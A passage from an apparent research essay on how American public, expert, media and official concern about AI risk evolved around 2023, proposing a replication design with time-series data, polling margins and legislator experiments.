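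Lenz's account may fit later years better. *Support for AI Development* (2024), which measured American opinion daily, found that Republican support for developing AI overtook Democratic support in 2024. Republicans may have been following their leaders, but the project also suggests that they may have liked the technology's growing commercial use or expected their party to be in power. Voters still had not divided much by party over regulation by 2026. In a survey reported in ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*, about two-thirds of Americans thought the government had done too little about AI, with almost no difference between the parties.

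People may form views on AI without following a leader. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023) used surveys from 2021 to link views on AI to general values, including dislike of risk and suspicion of new technology. Its model assumes that values shape views on AI and not the reverse, which seems reasonable because most people formed their attitude to risk long before they heard of chatbots. This would help explain why so many Americans were already worried about AI in 2015.

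### A replication for 2023

A study of the 2023 turn could combine Schiff's subject with Barberá's separation of groups. It would need four series, running from early 2022 so that it included a baseline before ChatGPT:

- **Experts and executives:** public statements by a list of people that the researchers fix in advance, using only information from before ChatGPT. Otherwise they might select people because they spoke out.
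- **Media:** articles and broadcasts that mention catastrophic AI risk.
- **Voters:** posts and searches by random samples of the public and by each party's supporters, with polls as a check.
- **Officials:** speeches, documents and posts, with catastrophic risk counted separately from AI risk in general.

The voters' series is the hardest to reconstruct, because nobody can go back and interview the public of 2023. The best surviving measure of unprompted concern may be an open question asking people to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century. Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* uses this question and counts answers such as "robots" as AI, but not "technology". The share naming AI rose from about 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, before the British prime minister endorsed the concern. That order fits the voters-led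 and common-shock accounts equally well. Part of the rise may not be real, because the participants came from a paid online panel and only the first study included Dutch people.

Two surveys are far too few for a time-series model, and daily polling is noisy unless the samples are large. If 10% of people name AI, a daily poll of 100 people has a margin of error of about 6 points. Combining a week's interviews reduces the margin to about 2 points but leaves only about 56 observations between ChatGPT's release and the end of 2023. A model with four groups and two weeks of history has to estimate nine numbers for each group from those observations. Daily data would give nearly 400 observations, but on most of those days no official mentioned catastrophe.

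Publication dates could also distort the results. In a model that uses daily data, the British white paper might appear to be a response to the pause letter, although officials had written the paper before the letter came out. Researchers would do better to use drafting dates where records survive, and to allow for delays of months as well as days.

Experiments could fill some of the gaps. Researchers could send randomly chosen legislators a poll of their own constituents on AI, for example, and see whether they then spoke about it more than legislators who received nothing. Each account predicts a different set of results:

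| Account | Time-series result that would favour it | Experimental result that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Voters led | Voters' worry predicts official statements, even with experts and media in the model | Legislators speak or act more after seeing that constituents are worried |
| Leaders moved first | Statements by experts or officials predict voters' worry, with little effect in return | The same warning causes more worry when it comes from a known leader |
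| Common shock | Each group reacts to new AI systems, and the groups barely predict one another once the model includes release dates | Seeing what a new system can do worries both voters and officials, without any warning |
| Opinion permitted | Experts or new systems predict official statements, and voters' worry adds nothing | Legislators hold back when constituents object, but do no more when constituents approve |
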